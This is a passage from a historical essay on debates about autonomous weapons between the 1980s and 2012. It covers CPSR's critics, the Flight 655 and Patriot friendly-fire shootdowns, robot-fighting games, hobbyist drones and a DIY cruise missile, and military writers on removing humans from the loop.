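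Five years later, Prowlers could follow a fence, notice a break in it and call other Prowlers for help. Geisenheyner wrote that the newest models, with the right software and sensors, could also aim automatic fire at an intruder. In practice, a remote operator gave the commands, because nobody in charge wanted to risk "the machine running wild". Those in charge had reached much the same conclusion as CPSR, but they were judging a new product and might change their minds once it had a record.

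*Newsweek* printed its headline about killer robots four months before *The Terminator* opened and 28 years before Human Rights Watch used the phrase. There is no evidence that any of these led to another. Rogers thought it naive to expect armies not to use robots, and suggested only that no robot should be able to start its own army.

### Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers track aircraft and help the crew to identify them. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain believed an Iranian fighter was coming at him. This was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, because the captain authorised the missiles.

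The Stanford students nevertheless used the incident as their main example of what could go wrong with an autonomous weapon. In *Arguments Against*, they wrote that Aegis had led the ship to fire, and they took the deaths as proof that better identification equipment could still produce terrible mistakes. On this reading, a complicated system gives its users false confidence, and giving it more authority would be reckless.

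The US Navy's 1988 investigation supported almost the opposite lesson. It found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but that crew members under stress had reported it descending and transmitting a military one. If the Aegis data was correct, a machine acting on that data alone might have let the plane pass.

The investigation's version fits the recorded data better, but it doesn't settle whether a machine should have made the decision. Aegis had measured an altitude and received a code, but it had not identified the aircraft as harmless. An automatic weapon programmed to fire at any aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have shot down Flight 655. The result would have depended on which rule someone had written beforehand, which was CPSR's point. The crew also had to compare successive altitude readings to work out whether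 the plane was climbing, so a better display might have helped more than either more or less automation.

### What four students found in 1995–96

The argument was twelve years old when the students made their website. Their introduction, *Autonomous Weapons*, starts with a line from *Terminator 2* and asks whether ordinary citizens should have nightmares about the film. The students thought such machines were a long way off, since experimental robots were still learning to pick up a glass of water without spilling it. But they considered the subject neglected and set out the arguments more fully than most professionals had.

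In favour of autonomous weapons, they listed:

- computers are precise and avoid human error;
- they process information faster than people;
- robots can take risks in place of soldiers, including in areas contaminated by nuclear, biological or chemical weapons;
- some kinds of defence, such as shooting down missiles from space, are beyond human ability;
- fewer people are needed to fight and supervise.

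Against them, they listed:

- software errors and misread data can kill the wrong people;
- the weapons may be too complicated to build or to test properly;
- they may cost too much to produce in large numbers;
- giving a machine the power to kill dehumanises war;
- a machine may not recognise surrender, and it can't take prisoners.

The students quoted a 1984 aerospace magazine, which reported that the armed forces could not afford to fire enough of the new missiles to gain confidence in them. Expensive weapons are therefore tested less than cheap ones before they are used in war.

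The students' most interesting point is about surrender, which they noticed designers had largely overlooked. Soldiers can surrender in many ways, and a missile that nobody can call back does not respond to any of them. The students did not believe any reasonable amount of engineering would solve this. Like the software argument, the point is partly a forecast about technology, but it also involves a legal duty. Using even a very accurate weapon breaks the law of war if it keeps firing at people who have surrendered.

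The students worried that the word "autonomous" might suggest that a mistake was the computer's fault and give everyone else an excuse. They relied on *Computing, research, and war* (Beusmans and Wieckert, 1989), which argued that responsibility must stay with the officer who orders an attack and the operator who chooses to fire. The designers share it, because they build in the description of what counts as a target. The students feared that people would deny a responsibility they really had. The later idea of a responsibility gap is a stronger claim, that these people are not responsible at all.

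Beusmans and Wieckert had taught a course on military computing at the University of California, Irvine, in 1987. They explain in *Computing, research, and war* that they wanted computer scientists to know what their work was for, but did not want them to refuse all military money. One student wrote afterwards that she or he had not realised how much advances in computing mattered to the military, and would have to think seriously about which jobs to accept.

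The Stanford students never quite decided what they wanted. They noted that the navy was keeping a person involved for more of its Tomahawk cruise missile's flight, and inferred that even the military found autonomy morally troubling, though the navy may simply have wanted more accurate strikes. In *Conclusion*, they admitted that the argument that autonomous weapons protect soldiers was hard to answer, and they proposed no ban or treaty. Of the 18 entries in their *Bibliography*, 12 date from 1984 to 1989. Their search method may partly explain this, but the most active years of the debate were clearly over.

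### Why the argument lost its audience

CPSR had grown out of fear of nuclear war, and that fear eased quickly after 1989. The group had 3,100 members and 21 chapters at its peak in 1988–89. Finn and DuPont report that membership fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995, even though computers were becoming part of everyday life. Foundation grants dried up, several founders became less active, and Chapman moved away. The group couldn't afford to replace him immediately.

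In 1990, the new Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned for freedom and privacy online, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties. It was the largest donation CPSR had ever received and probably saved the organisation. The next issue of the newsletter had almost nothing about weapons. Some members objected. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the programme on reliability and risk, and argued that world events had not made military software any safer. He was right, but few people still feared military software.

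The Gulf War of 1991 then seemed to refute the claim that complicated weapons would fail in battle. *Conclusion*, by the Stanford students, called the war a "splendid example" of successful autonomous machines, which was an exaggeration. People had chosen the targets for the cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs that impressed television viewers, and most of the bombs dropped in the war were unguided. Still, after CPSR's warnings about unreliable computers in war, the public had watched a war in which the computers appeared to work.

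Failures in artificial intelligence also hurt the movement, although they supported its predictions, because with no robot soldiers in prospect there was little to campaign against. In 1984, the army started work on a robot to handle ammunition under fire, but found that neither the computers nor the artificial intelligence was good enough. Geisenheyner reports that it settled for a remotely operated fork-lift. DARPA's land vehicle first ran in 1985, but by 1989 it was a test bed for researchers, and Geisenheyner did not expect autonomous fighting robots before the end of the century. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* puts the cost of Strategic Computing at a billion dollars over ten years. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA commissioned a history of the program, but the contract for it ended early.

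This success left the critics in a weak position later, because the objection that a weapon won't work disappears when somebody builds one that does. The obstacles that looked large in 1983 did not last. An ordinary phone now does more than 100 billion calculations a second, the top of DARPA's estimate of what the vehicle's vision would need. Modern systems also learn from examples instead of relying only on rules written by programmers, so one of the mechanisms CPSR described no longer fits them very well.

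The careful version of the argument is easier to defend than the slogan. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had written that a system may fail in a situation nobody foresaw, which can also be true of a system that works well on most days. But even this version is no objection to a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the soldier it replaces. Anyone who still objects to that weapon needs a different reason, such as who would answer for the deaths or whether a machine should decide about them at all. Suchman had raised the moral question inside CPSR in 1982. She later joined ICRAC, the committee for robot arms control that academics founded in 2009.

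## Games, home-built robots and online forums, 1977–2012

While members of CPSR argued about whether anyone could trust a computer in a war, other people were programming simulated robots to hunt each other, and by the 2000s hobbyists were building machines that could fly or aim by themselves. They mostly did it for fun. Very few left any record of contact with diplomats or campaigners, so their influence on the later debate is hard to show. But they ran into some of the practical problems of autonomous weapons early, on a scale small enough that anyone could see what had gone wrong.

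### The price of a robot tank

*Ogre* (1977), a board game by the American designer Steve Jackson, is about an intelligent tank. In the basic version, one player defends a command post with infantry and up to a dozen armoured units. The other has a single counter, the Ogre, a giant tank with a computer in place of a crew. It can keep advancing as it loses its guns, missiles and tracks one by one. Jackson credited Laumer's stories about Bolo tanks, so the link from fiction is documented in this case.

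Such a tank made no military sense. In *Notes on the Ogre*, Jackson explains that guided missiles had made it too cheap and easy to destroy a million-dollar tank. He therefore invented an armour that, in practice, only a nuclear weapon could break, and assumed that jamming and lasers would deal with the larger missiles.

A wargaming magazine had also dismissed robot fighting machines on the grounds that people were cheaper. Jackson called this "hogwash" and gave an example in which a robot brain costs $1 million, training a human operator costs $100,000, and the robot survives ten times as long with the same weapons. Training ten operators costs as much as one brain, but the human side loses ten sets of weapons and the robot side only one. Jackson made up the factor of ten, but a much smaller advantage would justify the expense. If a set of weapons cost $1 million, the robot would break even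 by lasting about 1.8 times as long as a person. Seven years later, the makers of the Prowler sentry robot based their sales pitch on a similar comparison with guards' wages.

The Ogre is autonomous only in the story, since a player makes all its decisions. The Space Gamer (1981) ran an article on playing the game alone, against an Ogre "programmed to kill". There is no evidence that the game influenced anyone planning or opposing real weapons. Jackson had to invent a solution to the problem of a cheap missile destroying an expensive machine. The problem has stayed more relevant than his solution, as cheap drones have shown in Ukraine.

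### Programs that nobody could interrupt

In RobotWar, each player writes a program for a robot with a radar and a gun, and then can only watch it fight. According to the manual, *RobotWar*, the robot's "brain is in complete control" during a battle. The manual sets the game in 2002, when governments have declared war hazardous to human health and robots do all the fighting. Silas Warner first wrote the game for PLATO, a network of computer terminals used mainly in universities, and Muse Software sold a version for the Apple II home computer from 1981. That version let five robots fight at once instead of two, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *Robot War* (2012).

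The manual includes a short routine for finding and shooting an enemy:

1. Turn the gun five degrees.
2. Send a radar beam in the same direction.
3. If the radar returns a positive number, there is no robot that way, so go back to step 1.
4. If it returns a negative number, there is a robot at that many metres. Set a shell to explode at that distance, fire, and go back to step 1.

If the radar returns −120, the robot fires a shell that explodes 120 metres away and probably hits something. If two players fight as a team and one robot crosses in front of the other at 120 metres, the radar returns −120 again and the robot shoots its partner. The routine has no bug, but its programmer assumed that every other robot was an enemy, which was true until the players formed a team.

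Shooting takes only two lines of code, but better programming would do little to help the robot choose whom to shoot, because its radar measures distance and does not identify the target. The players could agree that one robot will stay in the north-east corner and that the other will never fire there, but then an enemy could shelter in that corner.

Players seem to have thought more about the contest than about war. *Video-game robots*, a September 1982 article in the Christian Science Monitor, describes a club where one member compared watching a robot to "having your child out there" and another programmed the tactics his eight-year-old son suggested. Tom Poindexter's game CROBOTS worked in much the same way. His *Crobots manual* (1985) explains that players had to finish all their strategy before the game began.

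Core War had no robots, only competing programs. A. K. Dewdney, a Canadian computer scientist, introduced it to readers of *Scientific American* in May 1984. Two programs share a circular memory of 8,000 locations and take turns executing one instruction each. A program loses when it reaches an instruction it cannot execute, so each tries to overwrite the other.

One of the simplest fighting programs, Dwarf, is four locations long and writes a zero, which no program can execute, to every fifth location. It never looks for its opponent. It avoids hitting itself only because the memory has 8,000 locations, a multiple of five, so the zeros land in the same places on every circuit and miss the four that Dwarf occupies. If the memory had just one more location, the first zero of the second circuit would destroy Dwarf's own last instruction.

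Readers wanted each side in Core War to run several programs at once, and Dewdney adopted the idea in *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*. He then asked what would stop a program from attacking others on its own side. "A recognition system appears to be necessary," he wrote, but he did not offer one. Another reader had thought of planting a command in an enemy program that would make it switch sides.

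Dewdney's readers also sent him stories about programs that had spread out of control. Richard Skrenta, a high school student in Pittsburgh, had written one that copied itself from disk to disk and caused small errors. It spread to disks belonging to his friends and his maths teacher, and the program he wrote to remove it never worked as well as the original. Skrenta's program could damage only data, but Dewdney was uneasy about an accident involving software connected to weapons.

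Two later games with much larger audiences were about seizing control of weapons. In *Metal Gear Solid 4* (2008), private armies fight alongside uncrewed walking machines, and the villain wants control of the computer network that decides which soldiers' guns will fire. In *Call of Duty: Black Ops II*, a terrorist takes over the American drone fleet and turns it on American cities. P. W. Singer, a Washington researcher who had written a popular book on military robots, advised the game's makers.

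Influence in the other direction is much less likely. *Black Ops II* came out on 13 November 2012, only six days before the Human Rights Watch report against killer robots, far too late to have inspired it. The game may have made some readers more receptive to the report, but nobody seems to have measured this. Its plot, in which an enemy steals a country's drones, also gives people a reason to want better security, as Reagan's officials did after *WarGames*, but no particular reason to want a human to approve each shot.

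### Machines that could aim

Builders of fighting robots usually kept control of them. From the late 1970s, Mark Pauline's group Survival Research Laboratories staged shows in San Francisco in which large home-made machines smashed and burned things, including each other. The Robot Wars contests began in the same city in 1994 and became a BBC series in 1998, and BattleBots reached American television in 2000. Competitors mostly drove their machines by radio and tried to flip, saw or hammer the opponent to pieces in front of a cheering crowd. Tesla had forecast such contests between machines, and these stayed bloodless because only a trophy was at stake.

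In the 2000s, some hobbyists attached cameras and motors to paintball or airsoft guns, which fire paint capsules and plastic pellets. In a simple version, a computer compares each picture with the one before, treats whatever has changed as the target and points the gun at it. Such a gun may hit a man walking across a garden, but it will fire just as readily at a cat or a branch moving in the wind. The builder can program it to ignore red shirts, but it will then ignore an intruder in a red shirt too, and it will still fire at the builder if he forgets to wear his. The wristbands in Dick's "Second Variety" have the same weakness.

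If nobody approves its shots, such a toy selects and attacks targets by itself, as an autonomous weapon does under the Pentagon's definition. Its mistakes do little harm, so its builder can accept target recognition so poor that it would be criminal in a real weapon.

Engineers were asking about recognition in real weapons by the 1980s. RISKS, an online digest about computer failures, began in 1985 under the computer scientist Peter Neumann. In RISKS Digest (1987), Jonathan Jacky complained that a magazine cover story on smart weapons had confused autonomous weapons with weapons sent at a target that a soldier has chosen, and said he had "a lot of trouble" with the autonomous kind. The Pentagon would make the same distinction in 2012.

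The magazine described a bomb that would carry a stick-figure picture of a target, such as a railway bridge, and attack whatever matched it. Jacky doubted that computers could interpret images well enough and asked whether any reader knew of the project. Another weapon would scatter small munitions that searched for the "telltale signatures" of self-propelled guns. He asked what these signatures were and whether they really distinguished one vehicle from another. He also objected to articles that merely quoted one supporter and one critic, when somebody could design a test to find out which was right.

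Jacky's letter was the last item in the issue. Earlier items described bookshop magnets that could wipe software and a theatre lighting board that failed when a Secret Service agent used his radio during a visit by President Ford. That October, a reader announced *Computers in Battle*, the book to which Jacky had contributed, in *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (1987), so the forum did carry the critics' work to other computer specialists. But people used RISKS to report and discuss faults of every kind, and it had no campaign on weapons.

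### A pit of sharpened stakes

In January 1985, Phil Lemmons, the editor of the widely read computer magazine *Byte*, had objected instead to the word "autonomous" itself. *Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibility* (Lemmons, 1985) began with a school whose new computer scheduled some students' lunch for 8:30 in the morning. Somebody had forgotten to specify that lunch comes in the middle of the day, but people blamed the computer. Lemmons feared that generals and politicians would use the same excuse for much worse mistakes.

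Lemmons argued that an uncrewed tank is no more autonomous than a hidden pit of sharpened stakes, and he called autonomous weapons "glorified booby traps". Nobody doubts that the man who digs the pit is responsible when someone falls in, or that a terrorist who plants a time bomb is responsible for the people it kills, even if he meant to kill others. Lemmons concluded that people who decide to deploy autonomous weapons must bear responsibility for everything the weapons do, because otherwise a leader might one day explain a missing continent by saying that the weapon "was in a loop".

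This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to blame a machine, and it predates philosophers' arguments over a responsibility gap by about two decades. Its weakness is that the man with the pit knows what a pit does, while a commander using a complicated weapon may have had good reason to expect it to work as intended. People do not usually call someone a murderer for an accident he could not have foreseen. Lemmons could answer that a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do shouldn't deploy it. That would make his rule a severe limit on such weapons, although he said he was not arguing about their merits.

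Lemmons also dismissed alarm about computers. In the 1984 presidential debates, one candidate had suggested that the other's programmes might hand irrevocable military decisions to computers. Lemmons thought the candidate who said this was ignorant or a demagogue, because computers only follow instructions. CPSR drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact, because instructions written in advance can't cover everything.

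His editorial has one documented later use. The four Stanford students who built a website on autonomous weapons in 1995–96 quoted him in *Arguments Against*. They applied his remark that people can hardly foresee all circumstances to a machine that has to recognise surrender.

### A missile in the garage

Bruce Simpson, a New Zealand web developer who also built jet engines, was worried about how cheaply weapons could be built. In *The Low Cost Cruise Missile* (2002), he argued that a skilled person or small group could now build a guided missile from parts already on sale. According to AFP's *New Zealand man building cruise missile in garage, posting details on Net* (2003), he wrote on his website that American military experts had challenged this. He decided to prove it by building one for $5,000 and describing the work online.

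The New Zealand Herald reported that the story appeared in at least 22 foreign publications. The *Guardian* joked that the greatest threat to world security was sitting in a shed in New Zealand, but quoted the editor of a missile journal who thought the device would not get past air defences. Simpson said he turned down an Iranian company that wanted to invest. The tax authorities then bankrupted him, according to AFP's *Iran Woos New Zealand DIY Cruise Missile Builder* (2003). He gave up the project that December and blamed pressure from Washington. *D.I.Y. Cruise Missile Shot Down* (2003) quotes an official there who had called his efforts "extremely unhelpful".

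Readers of Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, posted 690 comments under PSaltyDS's *DIY Cruise Missile Grounded* (2003). The following July, a reader signing as js7a predicted in *DIY Cruise Missile Designer Turns Freelance* that cruise missiles, drones, and chemical and biological weapons would keep getting cheaper.

Simpson never flew the missile, so he did not prove his case. In response, Dennis Gormley, a specialist in missile proliferation, argued in *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons* that making the parts work together takes practical knowledge that a builder cannot buy. He thought a terrorist group would need at least two years and outside help to make even a small aircraft fly itself reliably. But he added that technology was changing fast enough to overturn this judgement.

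Cheap weapons can cause trouble even if they are not very good. SIPRI compared an American Patriot interceptor, at $2–5 million, with a cruise missile at $200,000 and a converted light aircraft at $50,000. Even at $2 million per interceptor, a defender who fires one at each converted aircraft spends 40 times as much as the attacker.

Simpson would have chosen where his missile went, so it would not have been an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. But he had noticed that guidance, once the hardest part to get, was becoming easy to buy. A missile like his would also need a sensor and a rule about targets to attack whatever it found. That rule could be as crude as the one in RobotWar if the missile's owner didn't care whom it hit.

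### Autopilots for everyone

The knowledge that Gormley thought terrorists would lack soon became much easier to get. In 2007, Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired* magazine, flew a model plane into a tree while trying to interest his children in technology. He and the children then built an autopilot from a Lego robot kit, and it flew better than he did. He set up a website, DIY Drones, where amateurs shared designs, software and advice. By October 2010 it had nearly 12,000 members, according to Robohub's *Amateur UAVs with Chris Anderson* (2010).

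Members of DIY Drones wanted an autopilot for under $1,000, when a very good one cost $10,000. The site's rules, which it still displays, require a "pilot in the loop" and a way to take manual control if something goes wrong. They forbid any discussion of military or weaponised drones, and moderators report suspicious posts to the authorities. Members may not debate the wisdom of military drones either, because Anderson's community avoids politics and religion. The rules were sensible for a hobby, but they meant that thousands of people who knew how cheap flying robots had become could not discuss the consequences for war there.

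Anderson had understood the danger almost at once. In *When your invention becomes a weapon*, an episode of *Should This Exist?*, he recalls an early commenter warning him that autopilots were subject to export controls. He found it funny that the government could treat Lego as a weapon. Later, he recognised the technology in photographs from Syria of drones that the armed group ISIS had used to drop bombs, though he did not know whose software they contained. He said that his company had never sold to ISIS, but that buyers resold its products online.

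He thinks inventors should tell the authorities what is possible and leave elected officials to set the limits. His interviewer objected that officials often understand too little to set them, and he agreed that this was a flaw in his argument. The bombers in Syria flew their drones by remote control, so their attacks are evidence of how cheap technology spreads but offer little evidence about machines choosing targets.

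### A rifle with two customers

American lawmakers moved quickly against a remote weapon used for hunting. In 2005, John Lockwood offered customers of his website, Live-Shot, the chance to shoot animals on a Texas ranch for a few hundred dollars. A rifle and a camera stood on a mount, and the customer aimed and fired from home with a mouse. The Los Angeles Times' *Online Hunting Firm Is Now the Quarry* reported that lawmakers in 15 states and Congress were already trying to shut him down when he had had only two customers. No animal was shot on the first known hunt, according to Mark's *Online Hunting Now a Target Out West* (2005).

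Supporters said the service would let disabled people hunt, while critics saw "video slaughter", as the Christian Science Monitor's *Hunting by remote control draws fire from all quarters* put it. The opposition was unusually broad. At a hearing on a Texas bill, a rifle association and animal welfare groups spoke on the same side, and only Lockwood and one other witness spoke against them, according to records at the Texas Legislative Reference Library. By 2024, about 42 states had banned remote or computer-assisted hunting, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Map of State Internet-Hunting Laws*.

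Debra Bowen, a California state senator, said Internet hunting was "the kind of technology I associate with warfare" (American City & County, *States move to outlaw hunting over Internet*). The armed forces were then firing missiles from Predator drones by remote control, and the state laws against Internet hunting did not affect them. The hunting website Live-Shot kept a human in the loop for every shot, which many later campaigners would ask armies to do.

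The bans are only weak evidence that people recoil from killing at a distance. Some did, but hunters mainly objected that internet hunting was not real hunting, an argument about fair sport that doesn't carry over to war. Lockwood was also easy to oppose because he had one ranch and hardly any customers. No state had to worry that a rival would gain an advantage by allowing internet hunting.

### An army of ants

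Daniel Suarez put the hobbyists' discoveries into a thriller, *Kill Decision*, in July 2012, four months before the Human Rights Watch report. In the novel, unknown people steal a biologist's research on African weaver ants and use it to control swarms of armed drones. Scientific American's *NeuroSCIence in FIction* describes the machines as cheap and simple, with one basic instruction, to behave like weaver ants, which kill anything that enters their territory.

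The plot avoids the problem that had defeated RobotWar players and worried Jacky. The hard part for an army is telling enemies from its own soldiers and from civilians, but someone who wants to kill whoever is in a place doesn't have to do that. The swarm relies more on numbers than on intelligence, and the drones are difficult to trace, so nobody knows whom to retaliate against. Alexander Rose, a designer of combat robots, praised the technology as "accurate and chilling". The campaign film *Slaughterbots* took up a similar idea in 2017.

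Anderson read *Kill Decision* on a plane, then opened his laptop and went back to writing software for swarms of drones. It occurred to him that a character in a novel would stop at this point. He remembers thinking, "I'm not gonna stop," and the book did not change what he did.

Very little of this fitted a debate about armies. The law of war does bind armed groups, but governments negotiate the treaties, review their own new weapons and answer to each other at conferences. Killing strangers with a home-made drone is already murder under ordinary law, and a disarmament treaty would add little. Officials could also address the problem through export controls. In 2002, the member countries of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which coordinates such controls, agreed to seek ways to keep missile technology away from terrorists. Simpson's critics and Anderson's contacts in government came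 from export control and counter-terrorism.

The professionals had also assumed for years that autonomous weapons would be expensive, and expense was one of the objections on the Stanford students' list. Most of the attention then went to whether a machine could meet a soldier's legal duties, a question that has no bearing on an attacker who ignores them.

The hobbyists' discovery was awkward for supporters of a ban. If anyone can build an autonomous weapon, a promise by governments not to build them may restrain only those who keep it. Suarez drew the opposite conclusion and called for a treaty in a public talk in June 2013. His view has some merit, because a hobbyist can build a few crude drones in a garage, but a swarm on the scale of the one in his novel needs factories, which governments can regulate. But the same factories make drones for farmers and film crews, and buyers can add weapons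 later.

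## How military writers argued over removing the human, 1991–2012

Anderson's drone hobbyists had agreed not to discuss war, but officers, engineers and defence officials had been arguing about armed robots in print for years. Some thought people would lose control of the fighting whatever anyone intended, while others wanted to give machines more control. An Army psychologist warned as early as 1992 that soldiers trusted one automatic weapon too much. Nearly all of these writers believed that the faster side would win. Officials kept promising that a human would stay in the loop, but what they meant by that changed.

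### A history written by a robot

Manuel DeLanda, a civilian film-maker and programmer in New York, published the most ambitious account, *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, in 1991. He imagined a robot writing the history of its own ancestors. The robot would focus on the moments when a skill passed from people to machines, as when gunners' calculations moved into printed tables and then into computers, whereas a human historian would write about inventors and generals. In the robot's history, people are like the insects that pollinate flowers, useful to machines that can't yet reproduce by themselves.

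DeLanda distinguished machines that advise people from machines that act on their own conclusions, and he called weapons of the second kind predatory. One example was the Prowler, the 1984 sentry robot. He thought it was poor at telling friends from enemies, and he doubted that anyone had let it kill unsupervised. He worried more about how advisory machines come to make decisions. He reported that human players in RAND Corporation war games were so reluctant to start a nuclear war that researchers wrote programs to play the American and Soviet leaders instead. The officers in *WarGames* who fail to turn their keys are also replaced because of their reluctance.

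He also thought that removing people was bad generalship. A commander who runs a whole battle from headquarters by computer needs reliable information about everything, which is rarely available in war. Armies that let junior officers decide for themselves cope better when the information is wrong. DeLanda hoped for computers that would work with people, like the interactive machines that civilian programmers were building.

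DeLanda's robot historian is a clever device, but it makes the removal of people look like evolution. Heffernan's complaint about science fiction applies here too, because somebody ordered and paid for each of these weapons. DeLanda is more persuasive when he argues that a computer's advice becomes a decision once the person receiving it has no time or grounds to reject it.

### One third by law

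In 2000, the U.S. Congress set a target in *Public Law 106–398* for a third of the aircraft in the "operational deep strike force" to be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Senator John Warner, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and pushed for the targets, believed the public would no longer accept casualties on the scale of earlier wars. The law gave DARPA $100 million for demonstrations.

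The targets were smaller than they sound. Congress defined the strike force as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft, which numbered a little over 70, plus at least 30 uncrewed aircraft that could get through working air defences. Fewer than 40 of these drones would have made up a third of the force. The target for ground vehicles covered only those the Army bought through its Future Combat Systems programme.

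Neither target was met. The Air Force retired the F-117 in 2008 and had no uncrewed aircraft of the required kind in its strike force by 2010. The Pentagon cancelled the Future Combat Systems vehicles in 2009, so the fleet that was meant to be one-third uncrewed by 2015 was never built. Predators were flying constantly by then, but they could not have got past serious air defences, so they did not count towards the aircraft target.

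Congress had asked for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", not autonomous weapons, although its definitions also allowed autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Colonel Mike Leahy, the officer in charge of DARPA's combat drone, was firmer. He said in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Experts* that uncrewed did not mean autonomous, and that there would always be a human battle manager in the loop to select and attack targets. He also wanted the aircraft to cost no more than a third as much as the new crewed fighter.

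### Losing control without deciding to

Thomas Adams, a retired Army officer, did not believe that such promises could last. His article *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001) appeared in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. He treated the Senate committee's targets as a long step away from "human space", another writer's term for the part of a battle that people can see and hear. Radar had already let crews fire at green marks on a screen. The next weapons, he wrote, would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct, and their sensors would produce more information than anyone could absorb.

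An officer who needs 20 seconds to judge whether a possible target is real can make 180 decisions an hour. If the sensors report 1,000 possible targets an hour, the army needs six officers who do nothing else and never rest. It could hire them, leave most reports unchecked, or have a computer throw out the unlikely ones. The computer is the obvious choice and easy to defend, but the officer then sees only what it passes on. If the enemy's weapons fire without waiting for approval, somebody will next suggest that the computer handle the clearest cases by itself.

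On this account, humans can end up out of the loop without anyone wanting it. Adams thought people would keep a formal role in the system while the real decisions moved elsewhere. *Parameters* republished the piece, *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, a decade later (Adams, 2011). The argument is still current at the War College, where a contributor to its online journal, War Room (2026), expects people inside very fast systems to approve decisions in batches, defer too much to the computer's advice and change settings without permission.

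Adams underestimated how much choice an army has. It decides how many sensors and weapons to buy, and its commanders can set limits beforehand on where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what. People still make the decision, but earlier. Adams could best reply that an enemy may not accept the slower pace, and that a commander who fears losing will loosen the limits. That argument holds for some fights, such as stopping a missile, but much less for searching a village.

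Some officials welcomed the change that Adams feared. In 2003, Project Alpha, a group at US Joint Forces Command, was working on a study titled "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop". According to an article quoted in an August 2003 post on the blog Robotic Nation, the study was about robots that could replace people in many, perhaps most, combat jobs. The group thought networks of autonomous robots might be normal on the battlefield as early as 2025.

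Gordon Johnson, who led the command's work on robots, told the *New York Times* in February 2005 that its lawyers knew of "no prohibitions against robots making life-or-death decisions". People had asked him what would happen if a robot destroyed a school bus instead of a tank parked nearby. He replied that the military would not entrust a robot with that decision until it was confident the robot could make it. Johnson therefore regarded a human in the loop as something to keep until the tests were good enough, not as a matter of principle.

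The study became hard to find, though its title continued to circulate. Joint Forces Command closed in 2011, and when someone later asked librarians at the U.S. Naval War College (2014) for a copy, they could not find one.

### What Patriot crews were trained to trust

While Project Alpha was still at work, the Army got some evidence about confidence from Patriot, a ground-based system in service since 1984 that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode but only on the loop in automatic mode.

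John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for meeting the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where almost any risk of error seemed worth taking. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many friendly planes may be flying. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found its rules too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous cases, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

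In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Scud missiles flew too fast for an operator to take part in every step, so crews switched the system to automatic. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but nothing terrible happened, and Hawley recalls that the Army came home "very full of itself". In 1992 he wrote a paper urging caution, but he could not persuade the people who ran the system or its training.

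MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reported that American Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The aircraft were a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and three airmen died. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the crew followed the correct procedures, queried the aircraft electronically again and fired one missile in self-defence. Three minutes passed between the classification and the plane's destruction, which is quite long in missile defence, but extra time helps only if the crew has a reason to doubt the computer's classification. Petrov had a reason to doubt his warning in 1983 because five missiles made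 no sense as a first strike, whereas a single missile diving at a radar was a plausible attack.

Accounts differ on whether the shootdowns were automatic. Slides at MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give automatic as the likely mode, while The Cove describes a crew that checked the target and then engaged it. If a person did authorise the shot, having a human in the loop made no difference, because that person believed the computer.

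The F-18 case is clearer, and odder. After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. They had units put their launchers on standby and leave the system in automatic mode, so that it could pick a target but not shoot. The sequence then ran as follows:

1. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare.
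3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher that was ready was free to fire.
4. The first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F-18.

The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He blamed the Army for trusting the system naively and for treating supervision as an easier version of operating, when it is a different job and in some ways a worse one. A general who asked for Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

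When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, a computer that rarely confuses the two can still be wrong about many of the missiles it reports. Suppose 4,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every enemy missile, and the computer mistakes one friendly aircraft in 4,000 for a missile. It is right about friendly aircraft 99.975 per cent of the time, yet half of the "missiles" it reports are friendly aircraft. In 2003 the coalition flew tens of thousands of sorties and Iraq fired few missiles, so even a rare error was likely to matter. Crews preparing for a Soviet air attack would have seen a very different mix of friendly and enemy targets.

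Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the Pentagon's investigators named Patriot's automated functions as contributing factors in the 2003 mistake. A similar mistake occurred in December 2024, when a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter mistaken for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*.

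### Shooting at the rifle

In 2006, John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons centre in Virginia, cited Patriot's automatic mode as a legal precedent, but his slides did not mention the shootdowns. In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, he wanted to reduce the cost of using armed robots. At the time, each one had an operator to prevent it from killing someone by accident, which he called a "performance- and cost-killer" for anyone who wanted large numbers of them.

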